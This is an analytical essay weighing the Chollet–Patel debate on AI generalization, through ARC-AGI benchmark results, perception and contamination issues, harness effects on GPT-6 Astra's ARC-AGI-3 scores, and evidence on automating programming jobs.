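Patel had suspected that the models struggled with ARC partly because of the text format, and Chollet had replied that they could read the grids well enough. Days after OpenAI announced o3, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, published evidence for Patel's view in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He grouped the public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids and compared how often each model solved the small and the large ones.

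Models before o3-preview were good at the smallest puzzles but struggled once a puzzle had more than about 512 cells, whereas o3-preview could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,024 cells. If a model's limit rises past that size, it will suddenly solve many more puzzles, even if it has become only slightly better at finding rules.

The large puzzles might have harder rules, so Bober-Irizar looked at results that LeGris and colleagues had collected from online workers. The workers did about as well on large grids as on small ones. o3-preview did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

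He also ran a small experiment with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. He doubled the height and width of each puzzle by copying every row and column, which leaves the rule much the same.

```
Original        Enlarged

3 0             3 3 0 0
0 5             3 3 0 0
                0 0 5 5
                0 0 5 5
```

o1-mini had solved 39 puzzles at their normal size, but it solved only 8 of them when enlarged. Some of that loss could be luck, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. When Bober-Irizar gave o1-mini 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded it as solving, it solved only those 39 on the first try. But that is a loss of about a third, and enlarging the puzzles cost it four fifths. He didn't test people on the enlarged versions, though it is hard to see why they would struggle.

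The likely cause is that the model receives the grid row by row as one long string. In a wide grid, a cell and the one directly below it may be 60 tokens apart. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar had let Llama and GPT-4 attempt puzzles both row by row and column by column, which improved their performance by up to a factor of two. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports a similar weakness in GPT-4, which solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles presented as text. Its ability to identify objects depended heavily on the order in which it received the cells.

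Showing the model a picture of the grid may only replace one difficulty with another. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that an image keeps the grid's layout, but that models can blur details because they cut images into patches whose edges may not line up with the cells.

This evidence weakens Chollet's 2024 argument from ARC, which assumed that models could read the puzzles and failed only at finding the rules. o3-preview later solved most of the puzzles as text, but the format may still have held weaker models back. The evidence also makes o3's sudden improvement look less like a sudden improvement in reasoning. Chollet could answer that a general system should be able to handle a grid twice as wide. By his own scale, that requires only local generalization, which he thought language models had.

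### Right answers from the wrong rules

Three examples in a puzzle usually fit more than one rule. Suppose the tallest shape in every example stays, the others disappear, and the tallest shape also has the most cells. A solver who keeps the shape with the most cells will get the right answer until a test grid contains a low, wide shape with more cells than the tallest one.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by asking models to state their rule as well as produce a grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 ARC-like puzzles released in 2023. Each puzzle tests one simple concept, such as above and below, and is meant to be fairly easy for people. They gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both as text and as images, and had people judge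 whether the stated rules were correct.

With text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did, but their rules more often relied on surface features of the examples instead of the puzzle's concept. With images, far fewer of their grids were correct, although many of their rules still captured the right concept. Scoring only the grids would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the puzzles in text and underrate it in images.

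A model, like a person, may state a different rule from the one it used to find its answer. Beger and colleagues treated the stated rules as part of the answer, separate from the chain of thought. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the 2023 study had collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved. Even so, the result suggests one reason a high score might not carry over to new puzzles. Someone who understands "tallest" can use it in a new puzzle, but a rule about cell counts works only when it happens to give the same answer.

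### Trying a great many answers

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason not to read much into o3's score. They argue that ARC rewards massive trialling, in which a solver combines familiar operations in enormous numbers of ways and checks each combination against the example pairs, whose answers are known. Most problems outside of puzzles don't let a solver test thousands of solutions before choosing one. Pfister and Jud also cite an estimate of about $346,000 for o3's computing costs on the semi-private set, and point out that contest entries had to work within strict limits.

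The cost is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the money went to making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, but o3-preview had already scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. Each attempt was long enough to contain many guesses, but far fewer than the billions of combinations a blind search through five-step programs would have to try. The model must have been choosing promising rules to try, which is the part of the work Chollet had wanted a neural network to do.

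Pfister and Jud are more convincing about which problems let a solver try many guesses. In ARC-AGI-1, a wrong guess has no consequences until the solver submits it. A person learning to use an unfamiliar machine has to press the buttons to find out what they do, and may break something. ARC-AGI-1 can't show whether a model that reasons well about puzzles would also learn well from a few tries when mistakes can do damage.

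### Knowing the format

In 2025, ARC Prize found a sign that a leading model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had been trained on its puzzles. ARC tasks store colours as digits, and programs that display them conventionally show 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize's test prompt contains only the digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the newest benchmark, reports that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The paper concludes that the training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

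Knowing the colours doesn't help anyone solve a puzzle, and a model could have learned them from code on GitHub. The larger concern in the paper is that laboratories can now produce practice puzzles almost without limit. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would resemble at least one practice puzzle. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether or not the laboratories intended it. The paper's only evidence is the colour names, which show familiarity with the format rather than this kind of training.

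Researchers later wrote a second set of puzzles for the same purpose as ConceptARC, which allows a rough check. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored notably higher on the original puzzles than on the new ones, which the researchers judged to be easier or at least no harder. They think some recent models may have trained on the originals. That would inflate scores such as the 86.67% that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B got on the original set, compared with 25.56% for the older Qwen3-32B. But newer models also beat older ones on the new puzzles, with similar patterns, so exposure to the originals can't fully explain the improvement.

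### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles kept the grids, the colours and the few example pairs, but their rules are harder to work out. A solver may have to apply several rules at once, or in a sequence where each step depends on the one before. Some puzzles also use shapes as symbols. For instance, a small key in one corner might show what should happen to each kind of shape elsewhere in the grid.

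More than 400 people without special training tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only the ones that people could solve. The test is harder than ARC-AGI-1 for people too. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the average time to solve a puzzle as about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2.

In December 2024, in the same post where he called o3 a breakthrough, Chollet forecast that the new puzzles might bring its score below 30%, even with a lot of computing. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 53% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at medium effort, but *ARC-AGI-2*, published in May, reports a score of only 3.0% on the new benchmark. This isn't a perfect test of the forecast, since the released model was weaker than o3-preview, but the drop is still large for a model that supposedly could recombine what it knew into new programs.

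Scores soon rose. ARC Prize had Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% by the end of 2025 and recorded a score of 92.5% in July 2026, about fourteen months after o3's 3.0%. OpenAI reported 95.0% in September, though that is the company's own figure.

A model specialized for one set of puzzles can do much worse on another. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that researchers built around the structure of ARC grids and trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Combining eight such models raised these figures to about 80% and 22%.

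The commercial models that later passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 clearly had something this one lacks. It could be practice on the kinds of combinations that ARC-AGI-2 uses, or a better general ability to combine rules. If ARC Prize is right about how the laboratories trained their models, it is probably both.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys, usually with an undo button or the option of clicking a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, new players have to experiment to find out which shape they control and what the guards do.

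Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. As in the earlier versions, the designers allowed only core knowledge and avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures.

They also tried to keep the games from resembling one another by looking for a single program that could play two games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. If one existed, the games had too much in common. Chollet had explained grokking by the same principle.

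ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half of them for testing commercial models and half for the contest. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one.

#### Counting the moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those used to learn how the game works. Of all the ARC benchmarks, this one comes closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence, with actions as the measure of experience. For each level a model finishes, the scorer divides the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result.

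```
level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²
```

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The fifth level is worth five times as much as the first.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
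| 4 | 4 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.89 out of 15, so the model scores 19.3% on the game even though it beat four of the five levels. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the squaring with a level that takes a person 10 actions and a model 100, which would earn 1%. In official tests, however, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a level that slow would earn nothing. A model can earn a little extra credit for being more efficient than the baseline, but a game's total can't exceed 100%.

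ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark with the claim that humans score 100%, although not every tester finished every game. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two of them finished. The human baseline is roughly the median among those who completed a level, so people who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI later estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

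The models scored far below either figure. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. A month earlier, Vahdati and colleagues had reported a best score above 96% on ARC-AGI-1.

#### What the model gets to remember

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model each new frame, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. It can also contain advice or tools that its designers chose after studying the games.

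ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the other games. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that a hand-built harness helps on games its designers have seen but not on unseen ones, but that doesn't quite follow from the example. TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper says the researchers worked from, so the harness apparently carried over to one unfamiliar game but not to another. The 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to win, so grid perception wasn't what kept it at zero, at least on that game.

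ARC Prize kept its harness plain so that scores would reflect the models rather than the ingenuity of harness designers. But a plain harness can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

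OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Still, the changes gave the model no advice about the games. The plain harness had been a stricter test for models than for people, who could remember their plans from one key press to the next.

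### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. It tested the model with its Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others.

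| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with March's 0.50%, because both come from ARC Prize's provider-neutral setup. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes this comparison and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. It notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

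The headline is overstated, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's own harness and similar help with memory, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones. The adapter explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, but not why Astra did so much better than Sol.

Brute force is also a poor explanation, because trying moves blindly would take far more actions than Astra used. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

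Astra's notes also suggest how it plays. For each game, it invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, which controls moved them, and which moves it planned. In another test, where it could also write code, it built a small program to navigate the maze game, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. This looks much like constructing a new procedure from a few observations, which Chollet had said language models couldn't do. He could point out that the model with code tools is a hybrid of the sort he had recommended, but Astra scored 99.9% without those tools.

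The 99.9% run was expensive compared with human testers. It cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus called the model impressive. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took Astra's notes as a vindication of that view. But he said nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks where a computer can't check the answer. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI. It acknowledged that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't capture the complexity of the real world.

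No newer result had changed this by late November. EconoTimes (2026) still reported the September scores on 28 October. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives results only for professional work, coding and everyday tasks, not for ARC-AGI-3.

### Narrow skill or general improvement

The same history can support either man's view.

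| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | over 96% (February 2026) | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

Someone on Chollet's side can point to the early scores on newer tests. If o3 had learned to work out new rules in general, it should have scored more than 3% when the rules became more complicated. Models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 when ARC-AGI-3 came out, yet none of the four that ARC Prize listed at launch reached 1% on the new test. Both times, the models' ability was narrower than one would have inferred from their older scores.

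However, the drops exaggerate how narrow the models were. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people ten times as long, so almost anyone's score would fall. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that wins every level but takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores only 11%. The plain harness also made the models lose their plans. ARC Prize designs each new benchmark around what current systems lack, so a low first score is likely.

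Someone on Patel's side can point to how fast the scores recovered, which took less than two years even in the slowest case. Models failed each test at first and then mostly solved it, as Patel had said they did with other benchmarks. The times in the table don't establish a trend, because the later scores are at different levels and only the first entry covers a test that was already years old.

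However, each recovery came from a different model than the one that had done badly. o3 did not learn to solve ARC-AGI-2, and Opus 4.6 did not learn to play the games. Companies trained new models after the new format was public, possibly on thousands of similar puzzles or games, and by Chollet's definition some of the credit for adapting then belongs to the companies' engineers. A model that had become general should do well on the next format without such preparation.

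This objection is strongest for ARC-AGI-2, which has many public puzzles and rules that a computer can vary endlessly. It is weaker for ARC-AGI-3 because the hidden games differ from the public ones by design. According to ARC Prize, a contestant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not predict scores on the hidden ones well. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the company trained Astra on many games of its own invention. But Astra had to discover each hidden game's rules while playing, and it did so in fewer moves than the typical person who succeeded.

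The resets show that individual models were narrower than their scores implied, but the recoveries show that their successors had improved at more than the old puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 result also counts against the strong version of Chollet's claim, that language models can't adapt to anything new while they run. It doesn't show how Astra would do on a kind of test that didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. Opus 4.6 faced something like that in March and scored almost nothing. A high score for Astra on an equally unfamiliar benchmark, on the day the benchmark came out, would be much better evidence for Patel's view than another quick recovery.

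### How the two men's views have changed

Chollet has narrowed his claim. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which credits him as the benchmark's designer, still describes language models without test-time reasoning as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval", and reports that the newest of them do badly even on ARC-AGI-1. It exempts reasoning models, which it says have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In June 2024, Chollet had already conceded that a language model could adapt if someone retrained it on each puzzle, as Cole did, or combined it with program search.

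The paper's new objection is that reasoning models do well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a computer can check their answers during training. By contrast, it says, human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong, since a person who knows no chemistry can't reason well about chemical reactions either. It would be fairer to say that people need less knowledge before they can start. The paper appeared in April, before Astra's results. ARC Prize called those results "meaningful progress towards generalization" in a September post that thanked Chollet for reviewing it.

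Patel has moved some way towards Chollet's view. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that the main obstacle is models' lack of continual learning. A new employee is often little use at first but improves over months by noticing mistakes and learning how the work is done, while a model starts each session with the same abilities as before. Chollet had similarly complained about frozen weights in the interview, though he meant learning a single new puzzle and Patel meant learning that lasts for months. Within a single game, Astra can now do much of what Chollet asked for. The ARC benchmarks don't test the longer-term learning Patel says is missing, because a model doesn't have to remember anything from one game to the next.

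## Whether jobs can be automated by skill alone

Patel's 2025 essay was about how well models perform at work. He had already pressed Chollet on this subject for more than fifteen minutes in the interview. Patel asked him to imagine a programmer at Google arriving in the morning and to name the first thing she does that couldn't come from a stored template. If most paid work can be done from stored templates, a system could take over most jobs without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

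### The programmer's first day

Chollet first answered that every person's day is full of novelty, whether or not they are a programmer. Patel then asked when an employer would notice that a remote programmer had been replaced with a language model. Chollet offered to send the programmer an ARC puzzle, but Patel wanted something that was part of the job. Finally, Patel asked Chollet to imagine that he, Patel, was a junior programmer who was secretly a language model. When he asked how soon his boss would find out, Chollet said, "Probably on the first day."

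His reason was that programmers meet new problems all the time. He thought the essence of the work was building a mental model of the problem, and that syntax was a detail. He used generative AI very little in his own programming, and before that he had made little use of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. He said other engineers were using language models in place of Stack Overflow, to copy and paste code for very common actions.

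Patel objected that anyone can give ChatGPT a specification and get a program back. Chollet said this works as long as there are many examples of such a program online. When Patel said users can also change arbitrary details, such as the kind of server the program has to run on, Chollet replied, "If that were true, there would be no software engineers today."

A model may often cope with an unfamiliar request and still fail too often to work alone. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task correctly only about 36% of the time, so the employer still needs engineers. Later in the interview, Patel made a related point about HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A small model might solve a problem once in a thousand tries, a bigger one once in a hundred, and the next once in ten. He thought models have the right idea well before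 they are reliable. No company would employ a programmer who is right one time in ten, even though that programmer has some understanding of the problem.

The thought experiment also can't isolate the effect of novelty. A model might reveal itself on the first day by losing track of a long conversation, or because it lacked access to the company's files. Human beginners also make many mistakes on their first day. Patel had asked for a task that would expose the model, but Chollet never described one.

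### What a job without change would look like

Patel later proposed a more extreme case, in which a company records the screen of every remote worker, trains a model on the recordings, and replaces all the workers. When he asked whether Chollet's view allowed for this, Chollet said "Sure" and added that memorization can automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution". Patel asked whether most jobs were like that, and Chollet said that one could potentially automate lots of things.

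A job's distribution is the range of situations it produces and how often each comes up. It is static if that range stays the same. In a February 2024 post that Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that usefulness across "a set of known, fixed scenarios" does not require intelligence. The scenarios are known only if the training data covers nearly all of them, and fixed only if next year's work resembles the work in the data.

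Chollet's two answers are consistent with each other, because programming might change constantly while other jobs do not. They are harder to reconcile with his claim that everyday life is too novel for any language model. If that were also true of work, no job would be static enough to automate. The obvious way to resolve this is to distinguish the worker's whole day from the tasks the employer pays for. An invoice clerk may have to deal with a cancelled train, a new colleague and a jammed printer, but software that replaces her only has to process invoices.

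Few jobs are entirely static, but automation can still replace most of the people who do a job that isn't. In an office of 50 clerks where 98% of cases are routine and the other 2% take ten times as long, automating the routine cases would leave enough work for only eight or nine clerks.

```
Routine work:    98 cases × 1 unit of time     =  98
Unusual work:     2 cases × 10 units of time   =  20
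Share left for people:  20 ÷ 118               ≈  17%
```

If software handles all the routine cases, eight or nine clerks can do the rest. This works only if the software can tell which cases are unusual. A model that applies the nearest stored method to every case will get some of the unusual ones wrong without anyone noticing, so people will have to check all its work.

Whether skill alone can automate a job also depends on how quickly the job changes. Chollet said a self-driving car that works in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left, and even in New York, because engineers have to train it for each city. Patel agreed that self-driving cars aren't AGI. But a company that trained its cars for London before launching there could still put London's taxi drivers out of work, because driving rules change rarely enough for engineers to keep up. In a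 job where the rules change every day, retraining would come too late, and the worker would have to adapt on the spot.

A job is static enough to automate by skill alone if someone can record most of its cases, the rest are recognizable, and the job changes more slowly than engineers can retrain the model. Jobs meet these conditions to different degrees, and neither Chollet nor Patel estimated how many qualify. Patel also set aside jobs such as sales, where customers may want to deal with a person however well a machine performs.

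### Whether the distinction matters if the work gets done

Patel asked whether people would still say that models only do "memorization-laden programming tasks" after models had replaced all programmers and were producing a trillion dollars' worth of code. He pointed out that most people don't come up with new theorems. They use skills and techniques they have learned, which sounded to him like what Chollet called memorization. If a model can do the same, an employer has little reason to ask whether it is intelligent.

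Chollet himself raised the objection that if all this economic value is possible without intelligence, maybe nobody needs intelligence. He replied that people need it as soon as they have to deal with "change, novelty, and uncertainty". He said he had been telling people for years that scaling up deep learning would keep paying off but would not lead to AGI. Language models could therefore earn trillions of dollars without refuting his view.

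Patel is right that the distinction between skill and intelligence makes no difference to someone who has just lost a job. But in his scenario, the model learns its skills from recordings of people at work, and once those people are gone, nobody is left to record how to do the job under a new law or with a new product. Either people or the model must first work out the new method. If the company keeps some staff to do this, not all the remote workers are gone. If the model does it, the model is adapting to novelty, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

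The gap may be small in practice. One specialist could work out how to apply a new tax rule, and a company could use recordings of her work to retrain software that handles millions of returns. A handful of people would then do the adapting for an entire occupation, so Patel's economic point would still hold, though not his scenario of no human workers at all.

### More software engineers by 2029

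Patel also asked Chollet what he would say if all remote jobs like programming were automated within five years. Chollet instead predicted that in five years, by June 2029, there would be "more software engineers than there are today, not fewer".

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts software developers through a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, and a survey of households. For the employer survey, BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the May 2025 count. The count for May 2024, a month before the interview, comes from *Software Developers salary*, a web page that copies the official figures. For the household survey, BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives the 2024 average. Subtracting the 76,000 unemployed developers from the 2,330,000 in the labour force, as listed in BLS's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed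 occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, gives the 2025 average.

| US software developers | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey, May | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0% |
| Household survey, annual average | 2,077,000 | 2,254,000 | +8.5% |

Both counts rose, so the forecast is on course after its first year, at least in the United States. But the employer survey would be slow to show companies replacing developers, because it pools six rounds of responses from three years, and only two of the rounds behind the 2025 figure came after the interview. The household survey picks up changes faster, but BLS warns that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of other years, partly because a government shutdown prevented data collection in October.

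The boundaries of the occupation are also unclear. BLS lists "computer programmers" separately from software developers. The employer survey counts 92,230 programmers and the household survey about 381,000, so the number depends heavily on how each survey classifies jobs. A change in fashionable job titles could alter the count of software developers without anyone being hired or dismissed.

*The rise—and fall—of the software developer* (2024), which ADP Research published six days after the interview, reports that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the official employer survey, in which BLS counted 1,534,790 developers in May 2022 and about 120,000 more in May 2024. ADP Research dates the slowdown to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and describes a burst of hiring during the pandemic followed by layoffs. Some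 of the weak job market that people later associated with AI may therefore have had an older cause.

More recent figures don't settle whether the forecast is right either. The *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) from CompTIA, a trade association, counted 57,386 postings for software developers and engineers in May 2026, about 2,000 more than in April, but postings don't measure employment. BLS projects that employment of developers, quality assurance analysts and testers will grow 10% from 2025 to 2035. For developers alone, Wagedex, a site that republishes the official projections, lists a rise from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, or about 17,500 a year. This estimate could be wrong for the same reasons as Chollet's.

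#### What a head count can show

Even a clear result in 2029 would be weak evidence about whether models generalize. Suppose that AI lets each engineer produce 50% more. If cheaper software leads companies to want twice as much of it, they will need a third more engineers. If they want only 20% more, they will need a fifth fewer. The models have the same abilities in both cases. Interest rates, layoffs after a hiring boom and the movement of work to other countries can also raise or lower the number of engineers.

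Job losses among beginners can also be hard to see in the total. In the 2024 household survey, about 132,000 of the 2,077,000 developers were under 25. If all of them had lost their jobs, the total would have fallen by about 6%, less than it rose the following year. Chollet's forecast could therefore come true even if junior programmers like the one in Patel's thought experiment disappeared from the workforce.

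Chollet's forecast that the number of software engineers would grow doesn't test his theory very well. He had reasoned that if models could solve new problems, companies would not need software engineers. But if such models made many more projects worth starting, companies might hire more engineers.

### Coding agents as a test of novelty

The work itself is better evidence than the number of workers. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read a project's files, edit them, run the program and try again when something breaks. This goes beyond the Stack Overflow replacement Chollet described, where the programmer had to test the pasted snippet and fix it if it didn't work.

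Still, it is hard to tell from working software whether a model has done anything new. Public websites host code for thousands of similar login pages, payment forms and database queries. A company's code may be private, but its engineers use the same languages and habits as everyone else, so the file names may be the only part that is new to the model.

A large project isn't necessarily novel, since it may consist entirely of common parts. But an agent that combines familiar parts in a new arrangement is doing program synthesis in Chollet's sense. A critic who calls this retrieval should be able to find a close match for the whole arrangement in the model's training data, which outsiders can't check if the data is secret.

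Many projects also come with automated tests, which let an agent keep guessing until its code passes, much as the example pairs did for Greenblatt's ARC system. Passing shows that the agent's guesses were good enough to succeed within its budget, but not that it could have worked out what the program should do without the tests. Working that out is close to the part of programming that Chollet called essential.

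The amount of code an agent writes is an even worse measure. An agent could write most of a company's code by taking over the routine parts while people still solve the unfamiliar problems. Some of that code may also never reach a user. Counting finished releases would better measure how useful agents are, but it would include routine products too.

A fairer test would give an agent a job whose solution is unlikely to be in public code and let it work out what the job requires. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it wrote programs to help it play the maze game in ARC-AGI-3. The game may have resembled some in its training data, and it is much simpler than a company's software. But Astra built a model of an unfamiliar problem and turned that model into code, which Chollet said a language model would fail to do on its first day as a programmer.
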